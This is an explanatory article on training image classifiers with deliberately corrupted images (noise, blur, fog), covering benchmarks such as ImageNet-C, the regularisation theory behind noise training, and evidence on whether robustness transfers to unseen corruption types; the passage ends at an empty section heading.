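# Training vision systems on corrupted images: what it protects against in safety-critical use, and what it does not

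## What is corruption augmentation, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Corruption augmentation is a way of training image-recognition models in which developers deliberately degrade some of the training images, for instance with noise, blur or artificial fog, but keep the correct labels. They hope the model will still work when its camera produces degraded images in use.

Take a car whose software reads traffic signs. The camera photographs a stop sign, and a classifier (a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes) has to answer "stop". Fog changes the photograph in a way that atmospheric optics describes well. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, use the standard formula to add fog to simulated driving scenes:

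I(x) = J(x) · t(x) + A · (1 − t(x)), where t(x) = exp(−β · d(x))

Here J(x) is the colour that pixel x would have in clear air, A is the colour of the lit fog, d(x) is the distance to the object and β grows with the density of the fog. Suppose the visibility is 50 metres, the densest fog in their dataset, and the sign is 25 metres away. Then t is about 0.22, so 22% of the sign's own colour remains and the fog supplies the rest. If the fog has a brightness of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, a red of (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) becomes a pale pink of about (0.88, 0.72, 0.72). Although every pixel of the sign has changed, it is still a stop sign and the car still has to stop.

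A corruption, which some papers call pollution, is a non-malicious change to an image that leaves its correct label the same. How much it harms performance depends a good deal on the system. In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) built a collection of more than two million images of 14 kinds of traffic sign, using visual-effects software to add rain, snow, haze, lens dirt and other conditions at five strengths. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on clean signs from that collection. Under the heaviest simulated rain, the network got 57.9% of signs right, and its stated confidence was off by more than 30 percentage points on average. The full road system in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) has more information to work with, because it combines cameras with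 laser ranging and follows each sign over many frames. It missed 0.72% of signs in fog, its worst weather, and 0.52% in clear weather. The two results are for different tasks, so they can't be compared directly.

### Distribution shift, attacks and wrong labels

The training distribution is the population of images and labels from which a model's developers drew its training set, and the test distribution is the population the model meets in evaluation or use. When the two differ, which is called distribution shift, accuracy on one is a poor guide to accuracy on the other. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) sorts these shifts by whether the change is in the images (covariate shift), the frequencies of the labels (label shift) or the rule that connects an image to its label (concept shift). Fog causes covariate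 shift. A car that moves to a region with far more yield signs meets label shift, and it would meet concept shift if the same sign meant something else there.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) state the assumption formally in *Suppress and Diversify*. A corruption function h turns an image X into h(X), which has a different distribution from X but keeps the same label Y. The training goal is then a low average error over the whole set of corruptions.

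People often confuse corruptions with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that an attacker computes in order to make a model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate the two mathematically. For a classifier f, and images x with labels y from the original distribution, corruption robustness is an average over a set C of corruptions:

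average over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Adversarial robustness is a minimum over all perturbations δ smaller than some budget b:

minimum over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

Fog occurs regardless of a model's weaknesses, so average accuracy is a sensible measure. But a model can score 90% on this measure and still fail on every image under one corruption in ten. The score also depends on which corruptions are in C and how much weight each one has. Hendrycks and Dietterich want the weights to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world. For a particular product, that depends on its operational design domain, the stated conditions (such as roads, weather and light) in which the system is meant to work.

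Wrong labels, such as "stop" on a sharp photograph of a yield sign, are a separate problem. Corruption augmentation degrades the image but keeps the label correct. The literature uses "noisy data" for both degraded images and wrong labels, so it helps to check which one a paper means.

### Three simple corruptions

In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center use three corruptions, each of which can be defined in a line or two. Their images come from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour pictures (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes such as planes, cats and trucks.

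Additive Gaussian noise gives every pixel its own random nudge:

noisy(i, j) = clean(i, j) + n, with n drawn from a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation σ

This corruption imitates the grain a sensor produces in poor light. Its strength, or severity, is σ, and the study uses values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

Salt-and-pepper noise leaves most pixels alone and ruins the others:

- noisy(i, j) = the darkest possible value, with probability p/2
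- noisy(i, j) = the brightest possible value, with probability p/2
- noisy(i, j) = clean(i, j), with probability 1 − p

Faulty sensors and transmission errors produce specks like these. At the strongest setting, p = 0.2, about 205 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image turn black or white.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Mathematically it is a convolution of the image with a bell-shaped kernel G:

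blurred(i, j) = sum over u, v of G(u, v) · clean(i − u, j − v)

G(u, v) = 1/(2πσ²) · exp( −(u² + v²) / (2σ²) )

The blur gives a pixel at distance σ 61% as much weight as the central pixel, and one at distance 2σ 14% as much. The study sets σ to 0.5, 1 and 2 to imitate an out-of-focus lens. Blurring the same image with the same σ always gives the same result, whereas the two kinds of noise are random and give a different result each time.

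Weather corruptions are much less standardised. *FogDrive* computes fog from the true distance of every object, which is available in a simulator. Temel and colleagues made haze from a radial gradient, smoothing and changes of exposure, brightness and contrast, and placed it by hand, frame by frame, to suggest depth. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) removes 40% of the colour, shifts the rest towards blue and scatters 2,000 semi-transparent blobs over the picture. For a drone detector, *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) uses a fixed pattern that is thickest towards the middle of the image and needs no distances. All four are called "fog" or "haze", so a reader can learn little about what the model saw from the name of a corruption type.

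### The training procedure

A corruption type is one kind of corruption, such as motion blur, whatever its strength. With that term in place, the basic loop is short:

1. Draw an image x and its label y from the training set.
2. Decide at random whether to corrupt it. The fraction of training images that end up corrupted is the polluted share, or "pollution level" in some papers.
3. If the answer is yes, draw a corruption type and a severity from a menu that the developers have fixed beforehand, and apply them to x.
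4. Keep y exactly as it was.
5. Feed the image to the model, compute the loss L (a number that grows as the model gives less probability to y), and move the model's parameters θ a small step η in the direction that lowers it: θ ← θ − η · ∇L.

The loop then repeats, usually with many images at once. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues use 128 per step, with η = 0.01, and go through the training set 100 times. The idea is that visual cues wiped out by the corruption stop helping the classifier during training, so the updates favour cues that survive. Because all the extra work happens in training, the finished classifier takes no more computation to run, which is a large part of the appeal for a car or a drone with limited computing power.

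Studies corrupt their training images in different ways, which matters when comparing results. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues corrupt a random share of their 45,000 training images, testing nine shares from 0% to 100%. At 10%, 4,500 images are corrupted and 40,500 are clean. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues pair every clean image with a corrupted one and add the two losses, so half of the images used in training are corrupted. They also generate rain and snow with a second neural network that has learned what such weather looks like, while others use a formula.

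The corruptions used in training are chosen partly by considering what the camera will encounter. In *Safe Traffic Sign Recognition through Data Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicles Software*, Jöckel, Kläs and Martínez-Fernández had safety in mind when they added seven defects to photographs of German traffic signs: rain, dirt on the lens, steam on the lens, darkness, motion blur, dirt on the sign and backlight. Real examples of these defects are hard to collect, and examples that combine several are even harder. Their method lets the defects interact, so that wind slants the rain streaks and steam on a lens looks darker at night.

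Keeping the original label in step 4 can make the label wrong, because a strong enough corruption can remove what it describes from the image. Temel and colleagues included video-coding errors that can shift a sign out of its crop, so an image labelled "stop" may contain no stop sign. Most work keeps the label anyway, but one alternative is to make it less certain as the transformation gets stronger. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) tests several rules for doing this, including some based on human vision experiments, and finds that the benefit shrinks when several augmentations are combined.

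### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Since 2019, researchers have mostly compared methods on ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it from the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures in 1,000 classes. They applied 15 types of corruption at five severities each, producing 75 corrupted versions of every photograph.

| Group | The 15 test types | Extra type for tuning |
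|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise is the colour version of salt-and-pepper noise. Each image gets its own randomly generated fog. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so every image also has a slight second corruption from the compression.

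Researchers using the benchmark should not train on its 15 corruption types, or should say so if they do. Training on other distortions is fine. Hendrycks and Dietterich want to know how a model copes with something new, and training on the test types would make it look more robust than it is. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) add in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that once developers know a corruption, they can trivially adapt to it by putting it in the training set. An engineer who expects fog on the road has every reason to do that, and the rule does not forbid it in practice, because it is only meant to keep the benchmark a test of unexpected corruptions.

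The usual summary score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Write E(s, c) for the model's error rate on type c at severity s, and R(s, c) for that of a reference model, by convention AlexNet, an early image classifier. The corruption error for one type is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [R(1, c) + … + R(5, c)]

and mCE is the plain average of CE over the types. The division is there because some corruptions are harder than others.

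An invented benchmark with two corruption types, noise and fog, shows how mCE is calculated. Under noise, the model's error rates at the five severities are 30, 40, 60, 80 and 90%, which add up to 300, while the reference model's add up to 400. Under fog, the model's error rates are 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40%, which add up to 150, against 300 for the reference model. The corruption errors are 300/400 = 75% and 150/300 = 50%, and mCE is their average, 62.5%. mCE measures the model's errors relative to the reference model's, so it differs from the model's actual average error rate on the corrupted images, which is 45%.

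A second model with corruption errors of 25% for noise and 100% for fog would also score 62.5%, but in a car driving through fog it would be no better than the reference, so the errors for individual corruptions are worth checking too. ResNet-50, a widely used network that Hendrycks and Dietterich trained only on clean images, has an mCE of 76.7%, and its individual corruption errors range from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass.

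A model's mCE can also fall because the model makes fewer errors on all images, including clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative version, which subtracts each model's error on clean images before dividing. In the invented example, let the clean error be 15% for the model and 45% for the reference. Noise then gives (300 − 75)/(400 − 225), about 129%, and fog gives (150 − 75)/(300 − 225) = 100%. The relative score is about 114%, which means that the model makes fewer mistakes overall but its error rises more than the reference's when images are corrupted. Among real models, ResNet-50 has a relative score of 105%, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet. For the same reason, studies of augmentation should also report clean accuracy, the share of uncorrupted test images that the model classifies correctly.

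### In what sense it is the standard defence

Yang and colleagues call data augmentation "a dominant direction" in work on corruption robustness, and Mintun and colleagues describe it as a central technique. Wang and colleagues sort roughly sixty methods into data augmentation, learning strategies and network components. More than half fall under data augmentation, although nine of those alter images at test time. In *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) point out that the top corruption-robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, use only rule-based augmentation. Their own method, which beat earlier results on small-image benchmarks, is also a form of augmentation.

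Most of these statements are about augmentation in a broad sense, including cropping, recolouring and blending pictures together. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, for instance, call such handcrafted methods a "default component" of modern training pipelines. Training on the specific corruption one expects is a narrower practice. ImageNet-C's rule against it keeps it out of much of the benchmark literature, but it is more common in applied work. Panwar and colleagues name training on fog as one of two widely studied strategies for foggy driving. The other is to clean up the image first and pass it to a detector trained on clear weather. These papers are evidence about research, and they give little evidence of what car makers or hospital suppliers do in their own training runs.

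*Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) points to models already trained on very large datasets as an alternative to corruption augmentation. These models need only fine-tuning for the task at hand. The largest, called web-scale models, are trained on hundreds of millions of images or more from the internet.

### Three questions that look alike

"Does training on corrupted images help?" can mean at least three things, and papers do not always say which one they have tested.

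In the narrowest case, the model is trained and tested on the same type and severity of corruption, such as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3. Gains here are common and often large, and they show that the model can learn to handle a known corruption.

A test can also use the same corruption type as the training but at a different severity. This is closer to real use, where rain won't always fall at the strength the developers picked. Training at the test severity does not always give the best result. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained sign classifiers on generated snow and rain at severity 2 or 5 and tested them across the whole range. On the heaviest snow, training at severity 5 was better by two or three percentage points for some of their methods. But on the heaviest rain, which is severity 5, one method scored 70.2% after training at severity 2 and only 62.8% after training at severity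 5. A test counts as matched if it uses the same corruption type as the training, even at a different severity, so a matched result may not hold at every severity.

In the widest reading, the type of corruption changes between training and testing, for example from noise to fog. A type used in training is a seen corruption, any other is unseen, and a gain on one type that results from training on another is transfer. Nothing in the training loop guarantees transfer to an unseen type, since the loss never includes images of it. The distinction matters most to people writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A classifier may have excellent scores on the noise it trained on but no evidence that it works in fog.

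## How much does training on a corruption help against that same corruption?

Training on a corruption usually helps a lot against that same corruption, and a small number of corrupted training images provides most of the gain. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues, the German Aerospace Center team, measured this with Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and Gaussian blur. For each corruption type at mild, moderate and strong severity, they trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 with 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the training images corrupted. They ran each setting ten times and averaged the results because training is affected by chance, such as in the starting parameters and the order of the images.

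Every network was then tested twice on 10,000 new images, once with all the images clean and once with all of them corrupted by the type and severity used in that network's training. For comparison, a network trained only on clean images gets 92.9% of clean test images right, and random guessing among ten classes gets 10%.

The largest gain came with salt-and-pepper noise. At the strongest setting, the network trained on clean images had an accuracy of about 25%, which rose to about 91% when 10 to 20% of the training images had the noise. Under the strongest blur, accuracy rose from about 20% to above 80%, and under the two milder blurs it reached about 90%. Accuracy probably stayed lower under strong blur because blur removes fine detail from the whole image, whereas salt-and-pepper noise leaves four in five pixels intact.

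Accuracy under Gaussian noise also jumped once 5% of the training images were noisy, but it stayed lower at σ = 0.5 than at 0.1 or 0.3. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues conclude that mild or moderate noise gives the best balance. This comparison is slightly biased against strong noise, because the networks trained at σ = 0.5 were also tested on the noisiest images. The team did not test whether a network trained at σ = 0.3 would do any better on those images.

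For all three types, the gains flattened once roughly 10% of the training images were corrupted. On CIFAR-10, that is about 450 corrupted images per class, so the plateau may depend as much on the number of corrupted images as on their share. A developer with only 200 photographs of a rare traffic sign would have 20 corrupted ones at the same share, and the CIFAR-10 result does not show that 20 are enough.

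Training on corrupted images lowers accuracy on clean ones, and the loss grows with both the severity of the corruption and the share of training images corrupted. With salt-and-pepper noise, clean accuracy was about 92% at the mildest setting and 91% at the strongest. Gaussian noise lowered it slightly at σ = 0.1 and more at 0.3 and 0.5. Blur lowered it most, though not at the mildest setting, where clean accuracy was about 92%. For the two stronger blurs, the paper reports a "drop around 20%", which could mean a fall of 20 points or a fall to 20%.

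Every corrupted test in the study used the corruption type from training, so the results don't show whether the training helps against other types. The experiments therefore don't support the claim in the paper's discussion that the approach is "particularly valuable in safety-critical applications" because their environments are often unpredictable. In an unpredictable environment, developers can't know which corruption to train on.

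### Earlier studies on larger photographs

The pattern has been known for about a decade, and it also holds for photographs much larger than those in CIFAR-10. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) fine-tuned VGG-16, a network already trained on ImageNet, by training it for three more passes on various mixtures of sharp and blurred photographs. The blur imitates an out-of-focus lens by spreading each point over a disk, and its severity is the disk's radius in pixels. The scores below are top-5 accuracies, which count an answer as right if the true class is among the network's five best guesses.

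| Images used in fine-tuning | Sharp test images | Blur, radius 4 | Blur, radius 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 90.9% | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Sharp and radius 4 | 91.4% | 89.8% | 66.9% |
| Sharp and radius 8 | 91.0% | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| Sharp and radii 2, 4, 6, 8 | 90.6% | 89.4% | 87.0% |
| Radius 8 only | 16.1% | 67.0% | 88.4% |

Fine-tuning on both sharp and strongly blurred images recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost to strong blur, without reducing accuracy on sharp images. Fine-tuning on strongly blurred images alone added another half a point on strong blur but severely reduced accuracy on all other images. The table also shows that training on one strength of blur may help little at another. Training at radius 4 added only six points at radius 8.

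Deblurring the images first worked no better than fine-tuning on blurred images. Vasiljevic and colleagues gave a deblurring program the exact blur to undo, which a real camera system would seldom know. The original network then scored 87.0% on a subset of the strongly blurred images, after deblurring that took about four minutes per image. The network fine-tuned on the full range of blur radii scored 87.2% on the same images without deblurring.

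Recovery was less complete in semantic segmentation, where the network must locate things by assigning a class to every pixel. Strong blur cut the overlap between predicted and true regions from 70.0% to 23.1%. Fine-tuning raised it only to 43.0%, and reduced the overlap on sharp images to 68.2%. A car needs to locate the edge of the road as well as recognise it, so results from whole-image classification probably overstate the benefit of the method.

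Zhou, Song and Cheung (2017), in *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, combined motion blur, defocus and Gaussian noise in each photograph, at random strengths. AlexNet's error on ImageNet rose from 42.9% on clean images to 53.1% on the distorted ones. Fine-tuning only the first three layers, on 50,000 images, lowered the error on distorted images to 47.7%, recovering about half of the lost accuracy, and left the clean error at 42.9%. In smaller experiments, they also trained networks from scratch on distorted images, which worked better than fine-tuning when the distortion was strong.

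Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, distorted half the images in each training step, each at a new random severity. They scored networks by the area under the curve of accuracy against severity, roughly the average accuracy across severities. On Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, training on noise raised the score under noise from 0.58 to 0.79, and training on blur raised the score under blur from 0.35 to 0.71. A single network trained on both scored 0.80 under noise and 0.68 under blur. On the harder Caltech256, the network trained on both scored 0.52 under noise and 0.35 under blur, while networks trained on only one corruption scored 0.54 and 0.40 respectively. One network can therefore learn both corruptions, though it sometimes scores slightly lower on each than a network trained on that corruption alone.

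### Why it works: noise as a penalty

Training on a corruption helps against it partly because the training images then resemble the test images. But adding noise also changes which solution training leads to, and for a linear model a few lines of algebra show how.

Let the model predict a number y from an image x, written as a list of pixel values, by the weighted sum wᵀx. Add random noise n to the image. The noise is independent of x and y, has mean zero, and has covariance Σ, a matrix that records how strongly each pixel varies and which pixels vary together. The squared error on the noisy image is

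(wᵀ(x + n) − y)² = (wᵀx − y)² + 2(wᵀx − y)(wᵀn) + (wᵀn)²

Now average over the noise. The middle term vanishes because n has mean zero. The last term is the average of wᵀn nᵀw, which equals wᵀΣw. So

expected loss = (wᵀx − y)² + wᵀΣw

Training on noisy images is therefore the same as training on clean images with an added penalty on the weights. If every pixel gets independent noise of standard deviation σ, the penalty is σ²‖w‖², the same one used in ridge regression. If only a share q of the images is noisy, the penalty shrinks to q · wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance of the noise.

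A made-up example shows why such a penalty helps. Suppose a model tells two signs apart using two measurements. The first measurement is strong, +1 for sign A and −1 for sign B, and the second is faint, +0.1 and −0.1. The model should output +1 for A and −1 for B. On clean images, it can do this perfectly with either the weights (1, 0), which use the strong measurement, or the weights (0, 10), which amplify the faint one. Noise with σ = 0.5 on both measurements adds an expected squared error of 0.25 to the first solution and 25 to the second.

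| Weights | Error on clean images | Error on noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 10), one perfect fit to clean images | 0 | 25 |
| Best weights at a 10% polluted share: (0.97, 0.10) | 0.0006 | 0.24 |
| Best weights at a 100% polluted share: (0.79, 0.08) | 0.04 | 0.20 |

A 10% share is enough to rule out the fragile solution. Raising it to 100% helps little more under noise and increases the error on clean images, because the penalty shrinks the weights below the values that fit those images best. The German Aerospace Center's curves have a similar shape. A deep network is far more complicated than this, but it too can usually fit its clean training images in many ways.

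Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the result to smooth non-linear models, including neural networks. He expanded the network's output y(x + n) in powers of the noise and dropped everything beyond the second order. With independent noise of variance η² on each input, two extra terms appear in the loss. One contains the squared slopes of the output, and the other contains its curvature multiplied by the prediction error. Near the best solution the prediction errors average out to zero, so the curvature term drops out. With half the squared error as the loss, what remains is

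(η²/2) · average over images of Σₖ Σᵢ (∂yₖ/∂xᵢ)²

where yₖ is the network's output for class k and xᵢ is the i-th input value. Noise in training thus favours networks whose outputs change little when a pixel changes a little. For a linear model the slopes are the weights, and the formula reduces to the ridge penalty. Bishop found a similar penalty, with each squared slope divided by yₖ(1 − yₖ), for the cross-entropy loss common in classification.

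Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues describe their result as regularisation that improves generalisation. Regularisation means adding a pressure towards simpler or smoother solutions. Their explanation is plausible, but regularisation would usually be expected to help on new clean images too, and in their experiments clean accuracy stayed level or fell. Much of the gain could just as well come from training the network on the same corruption used in the test.

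### Where the approximation stops holding

The linear result is exact at any noise strength if the average covers all possible noise. In practice, each image gets a finite number of noise patterns. In *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, Dhifallah and Lu (2021) studied a model with fixed random features and a trained output layer. They found that Gaussian noise becomes equivalent to a weighted ridge penalty as the number of noise injections tends to infinity.

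Bishop's version also requires the noise to be small, but the noise levels that help against corruption are usually too large. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) tested the theory in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* by penalising the slopes directly. The penalty's effect was too small to account for the gains from training with Gaussian noise.

Kireev and colleagues also found that when they trained a network with noise of σ = 0.05 on every image, its loss was lowest on test images with almost that much noise and higher on images with less. They call this σ-overfitting. The penalty picture rules it out, because in the linear model less noise at test time always means a lower expected loss. Kireev and colleagues explain σ-overfitting by geometry. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and independent noise of σ = 0.05 on all of them nearly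 always adds up to a displacement of about 0.05 · √3072 ≈ 2.8. The noisy copies therefore lie on a thin shell around the clean image. Training lowers the loss on the shell but doesn't guarantee a low loss inside it, where the clean image is.

A different theory applies when the corruption is extreme. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, replaced a random fraction of the pixels in pictures of digits, Japanese characters and clothing with pure noise. Small networks trained on images with 80% of their pixels replaced still classified roughly 70% or more of clean test images correctly. The team derived that very wide networks trained on such heavily corrupted images learn to assign a new image to the class whose average training image it most resembles. Each corrupted image carries almost no signal,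 but averaging thousands of them cancels the noise. This rule suits centred digits but would presumably do badly on road scenes, where a sign can appear anywhere in the frame.

Many corruptions aren't independent zero-mean noise. Fog shifts the average brightness, so the middle term in the derivation no longer vanishes. A fixed blur has no randomness. It replaces x with a smoothed image Bx, so the loss becomes (wᵀBx − y)², with no separate penalty. Training on blur works because the network has to find cues that survive the smoothing, and Σ does not describe those cues.

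### Choosing the polluted share and the severity

No single proportion of corrupted images has proved best everywhere, but the evidence fairly consistently suggests keeping some training images clean. Dodge and Karam kept half of their training images clean, as did Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. After Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, the median amount of Gaussian noise needed to make it misclassify an image (measured as the length of the noise vector) nearly doubled, from 39.0 to 74.8. Its accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

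Kireev and colleagues compared adding noise to 50% and to 100% of the training images. On CIFAR-10, the 50% network scored 93.2% on clean images and the 100% network 92.5%, against 95.1% for a network trained without noise. On CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C, the 50% network scored 85.0% and the 100% network 80.5%, against 74.6% without noise. The CIFAR-10-C score averages 15 corruption types, so it does not only measure robustness to the noise used in training. The two networks also differed in noise strength, because the team tuned it separately for each share and chose σ = 0.1 at 50% and σ = 0.05 at 100%. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the 50% network was better on corrupted images (55.2% against 46.7%) but worse on clean ones (83.8% against 86.4%). So keeping half the images clean does not guarantee a smaller loss of clean accuracy if the noise on the other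 half is stronger.

The share of corrupted images can also change during training. In *Strategies for Robust Image Classification*, Cavey, Dolan and Stock (2020) compared corrupting every training image with corrupting a share that grew over time. Their clean-trained network scored 86.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images and about 63% under their strongest Gaussian noise. Corrupting every image added 21 points under that noise, and the growing share brought accuracy to within one point of the clean figure. They report that clean accuracy held up even when every training image was corrupted, including with blur up to σ = 1. This seems to conflict with the German Aerospace Center's result for the same σ, although the two teams used different networks and training schedules.

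The natural starting point for training severity is the severity expected in use. Tahmassebpur and colleagues varied the fraction of replaced pixels independently in training and testing, and for each test level, the best training level was close to the test level. But in the rain experiments of Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, training on moderate rain worked better on a heavy-rain test than training on heavy rain, so the rule needs checking for each corruption.

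Cameras rarely produce a corruption at just one severity, so training on a range of severities is more practical. Vasiljevic and colleagues' network trained on four blur radii did less than one point worse at radii 4 and 8 than networks trained on sharp images and only the radius being tested. Rusak and colleagues got good results by training with a single σ and leaving half the images clean, but found that the choice of σ was crucial.

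Training with stronger noise generally makes a network more robust to noise but less accurate on clean images. Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, found that adding Gaussian noise to whole images lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.2% to 94.1%. Adding noise only to a random square patch instead raised clean accuracy from 96.2% to 96.6%, and the average corruption error was also lower than with whole-image noise. They attribute this to the network still learning to use fine detail from the untouched part of the image. To choose the settings, they set a minimum clean accuracy and then took the most noise-robust network that met it.

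The more often a corruption occurs, the more clean accuracy is worth giving up to protect against it. With the strongest salt-and-pepper noise in the German Aerospace Center study, training on the noise raised accuracy by about 66 points on noisy images and lowered it by at most about two on clean ones. If all errors count equally, this training is worthwhile once roughly 3% of the camera's images have such noise. For a safety-critical system, the threshold could be much lower, because a faulty sensor can spoil every frame for minutes at a time, and a run of consecutive errors is more dangerous than the same number scattered over a year.

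## Does the protection carry over to corruption types not seen in training?

Training on one corruption type usually protects against similar types. It often does little for other types, and it can worsen performance on some of them. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) provided the best-known evidence in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, by testing people and networks on the same distorted photographs.

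### People and networks on the same images

ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart, so the team grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car, chair and knife. In a dark room, a participant saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to interrupt further visual processing. The participant then had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. Twelve experiments, each with a different distortion and three to six participants, produced 82,880 trials.

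Three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs did about as well as people on greyscale and false-colour images, but worse on the other distortions. Under strong uniform noise, which adds a random amount between two limits to each pixel, one network classified nearly every picture as a bottle. The human participants had practised for only about ten minutes per experiment and had presumably never seen many of these distortions before. Their scores show that a visual system can cope with unfamiliar distortions.

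Geirhos and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted images. They used nine conditions: ordinary colour, greyscale, low contrast, blur, high-pass filtering (which keeps only edges and fine detail), phase noise (which shifts the waves that make up an image), rotation, salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise. For each training image, they drew the severity at random from the levels used in testing. There were three sets of networks:

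- A1 to A9 each trained on a single condition, for 100 passes through the training set.
- B1 to B9 trained on uniform noise combined with another condition, for 200 passes.
- C1 and C2 trained on eight of the nine conditions, for 200 passes. One of them never trained on uniform noise, and the other never trained on salt-and-pepper noise.

The networks trained on a single distortion did much better than people on that distortion. On other distortions, they sometimes did slightly better than the network trained on ordinary colour images, and sometimes worse.

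| What the network trained on | Accuracy on uniform or salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|
| The same noise as in the test | Above 70% |
| All eight other conditions, including the other noise | 11 to 14% |
| Only the other noise | Close to chance |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 6.25% |

The two noises look much alike to people. The networks trained on eight conditions were highly accurate on all eight, so a developer who tested only those would have seen no sign of the failure on the ninth.

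Networks trained on uniform noise and another distortion did better than networks trained on a single distortion, including on a few distortions that neither group had trained on. Geirhos and colleagues warn that the longer training may explain much of the gain, because these networks trained for twice as long, and a network trained on uniform noise also became more accurate on that noise with 200 passes instead of 100.

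Researchers had seen signs of the problem earlier. Dodge and Karam found that networks fine-tuned on noise did not generalise to blur, nor did networks fine-tuned on blur generalise to noise. A preliminary version of the Geirhos study, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), reported that fine-tuning on uniform noise did not help with salt-and-pepper noise.

### How far the result reaches

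The experiment shows that a network can be accurate on many corruption types and still fail on a new one, but it is much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Both corruption types left out of training were noises, and the team had singled out uniform noise because it seemed to be among the hardest distortions for every network. They also trained only one network per condition, on about a fifth of ImageNet.

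The single-distortion networks were trained on few or no ordinary images, which could account for some of their worse performance on other distortions. Vasiljevic and colleagues found severe harm of this kind when they fine-tuned on strong blur alone, and far less when they mixed in sharp images. But a lack of ordinary images can't explain the failure on the noise types left out of training, because the networks trained on eight conditions had ordinary images in their training too.

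The noise was also very strong. Geirhos and colleagues converted each image to greyscale and cut its contrast to 30% before adding either kind. Uniform noise between −w and w has a standard deviation (σ) of w/√3, and cutting the contrast to 30% makes the noise about 3.3 times as strong relative to the image. Their three highest settings (w = 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9) are therefore equivalent to σ of about 0.67, 1.15 and 1.73 on a full-contrast image, ignoring clipping to the valid range. The strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has σ = 0.38.

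Rusak and colleagues made this objection in their 2020 paper, noting that the earlier study used "vastly higher noise severities" than theirs. Fine-tuning with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 raised their ResNet-50's accuracy on the 12 non-noise corruption types in ImageNet-C from 42.3% to 47.1%. So noise training can transfer to blur, weather and digital corruptions, but the gain is modest. The training recovered about a seventh of the accuracy lost on those 12 types relative to clean images. On the three noise types, the published averages imply that accuracy rose from about 27% to about 59%, recovering roughly two thirds of the loss.

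Severity can't be the whole explanation, because transfer was also poor at ordinary ImageNet-C severities. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) includes ResNet-50s trained on one or a few ImageNet-C types, with the type and severity chosen at random for each image. With some exceptions, they were robust only to the types they had trained on. Rusak and colleagues started from a network already trained on clean images and kept half the fine-tuning images clean, and either choice may have helped. None of these experiments tested these factors separately.

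Geirhos and colleagues concluded that augmentation with distortions "alone may be insufficient", and that nobody can train on every possible distortion. Each of their training images had only one distortion, drawn from a short list, so the results don't show whether a much broader mixture would work. The experiment dates from 2018, so it is also weak evidence about models trained on far more images. LAION-C, a benchmark from 2025, compares people with newer models.

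### Which types help, ignore or harm each other

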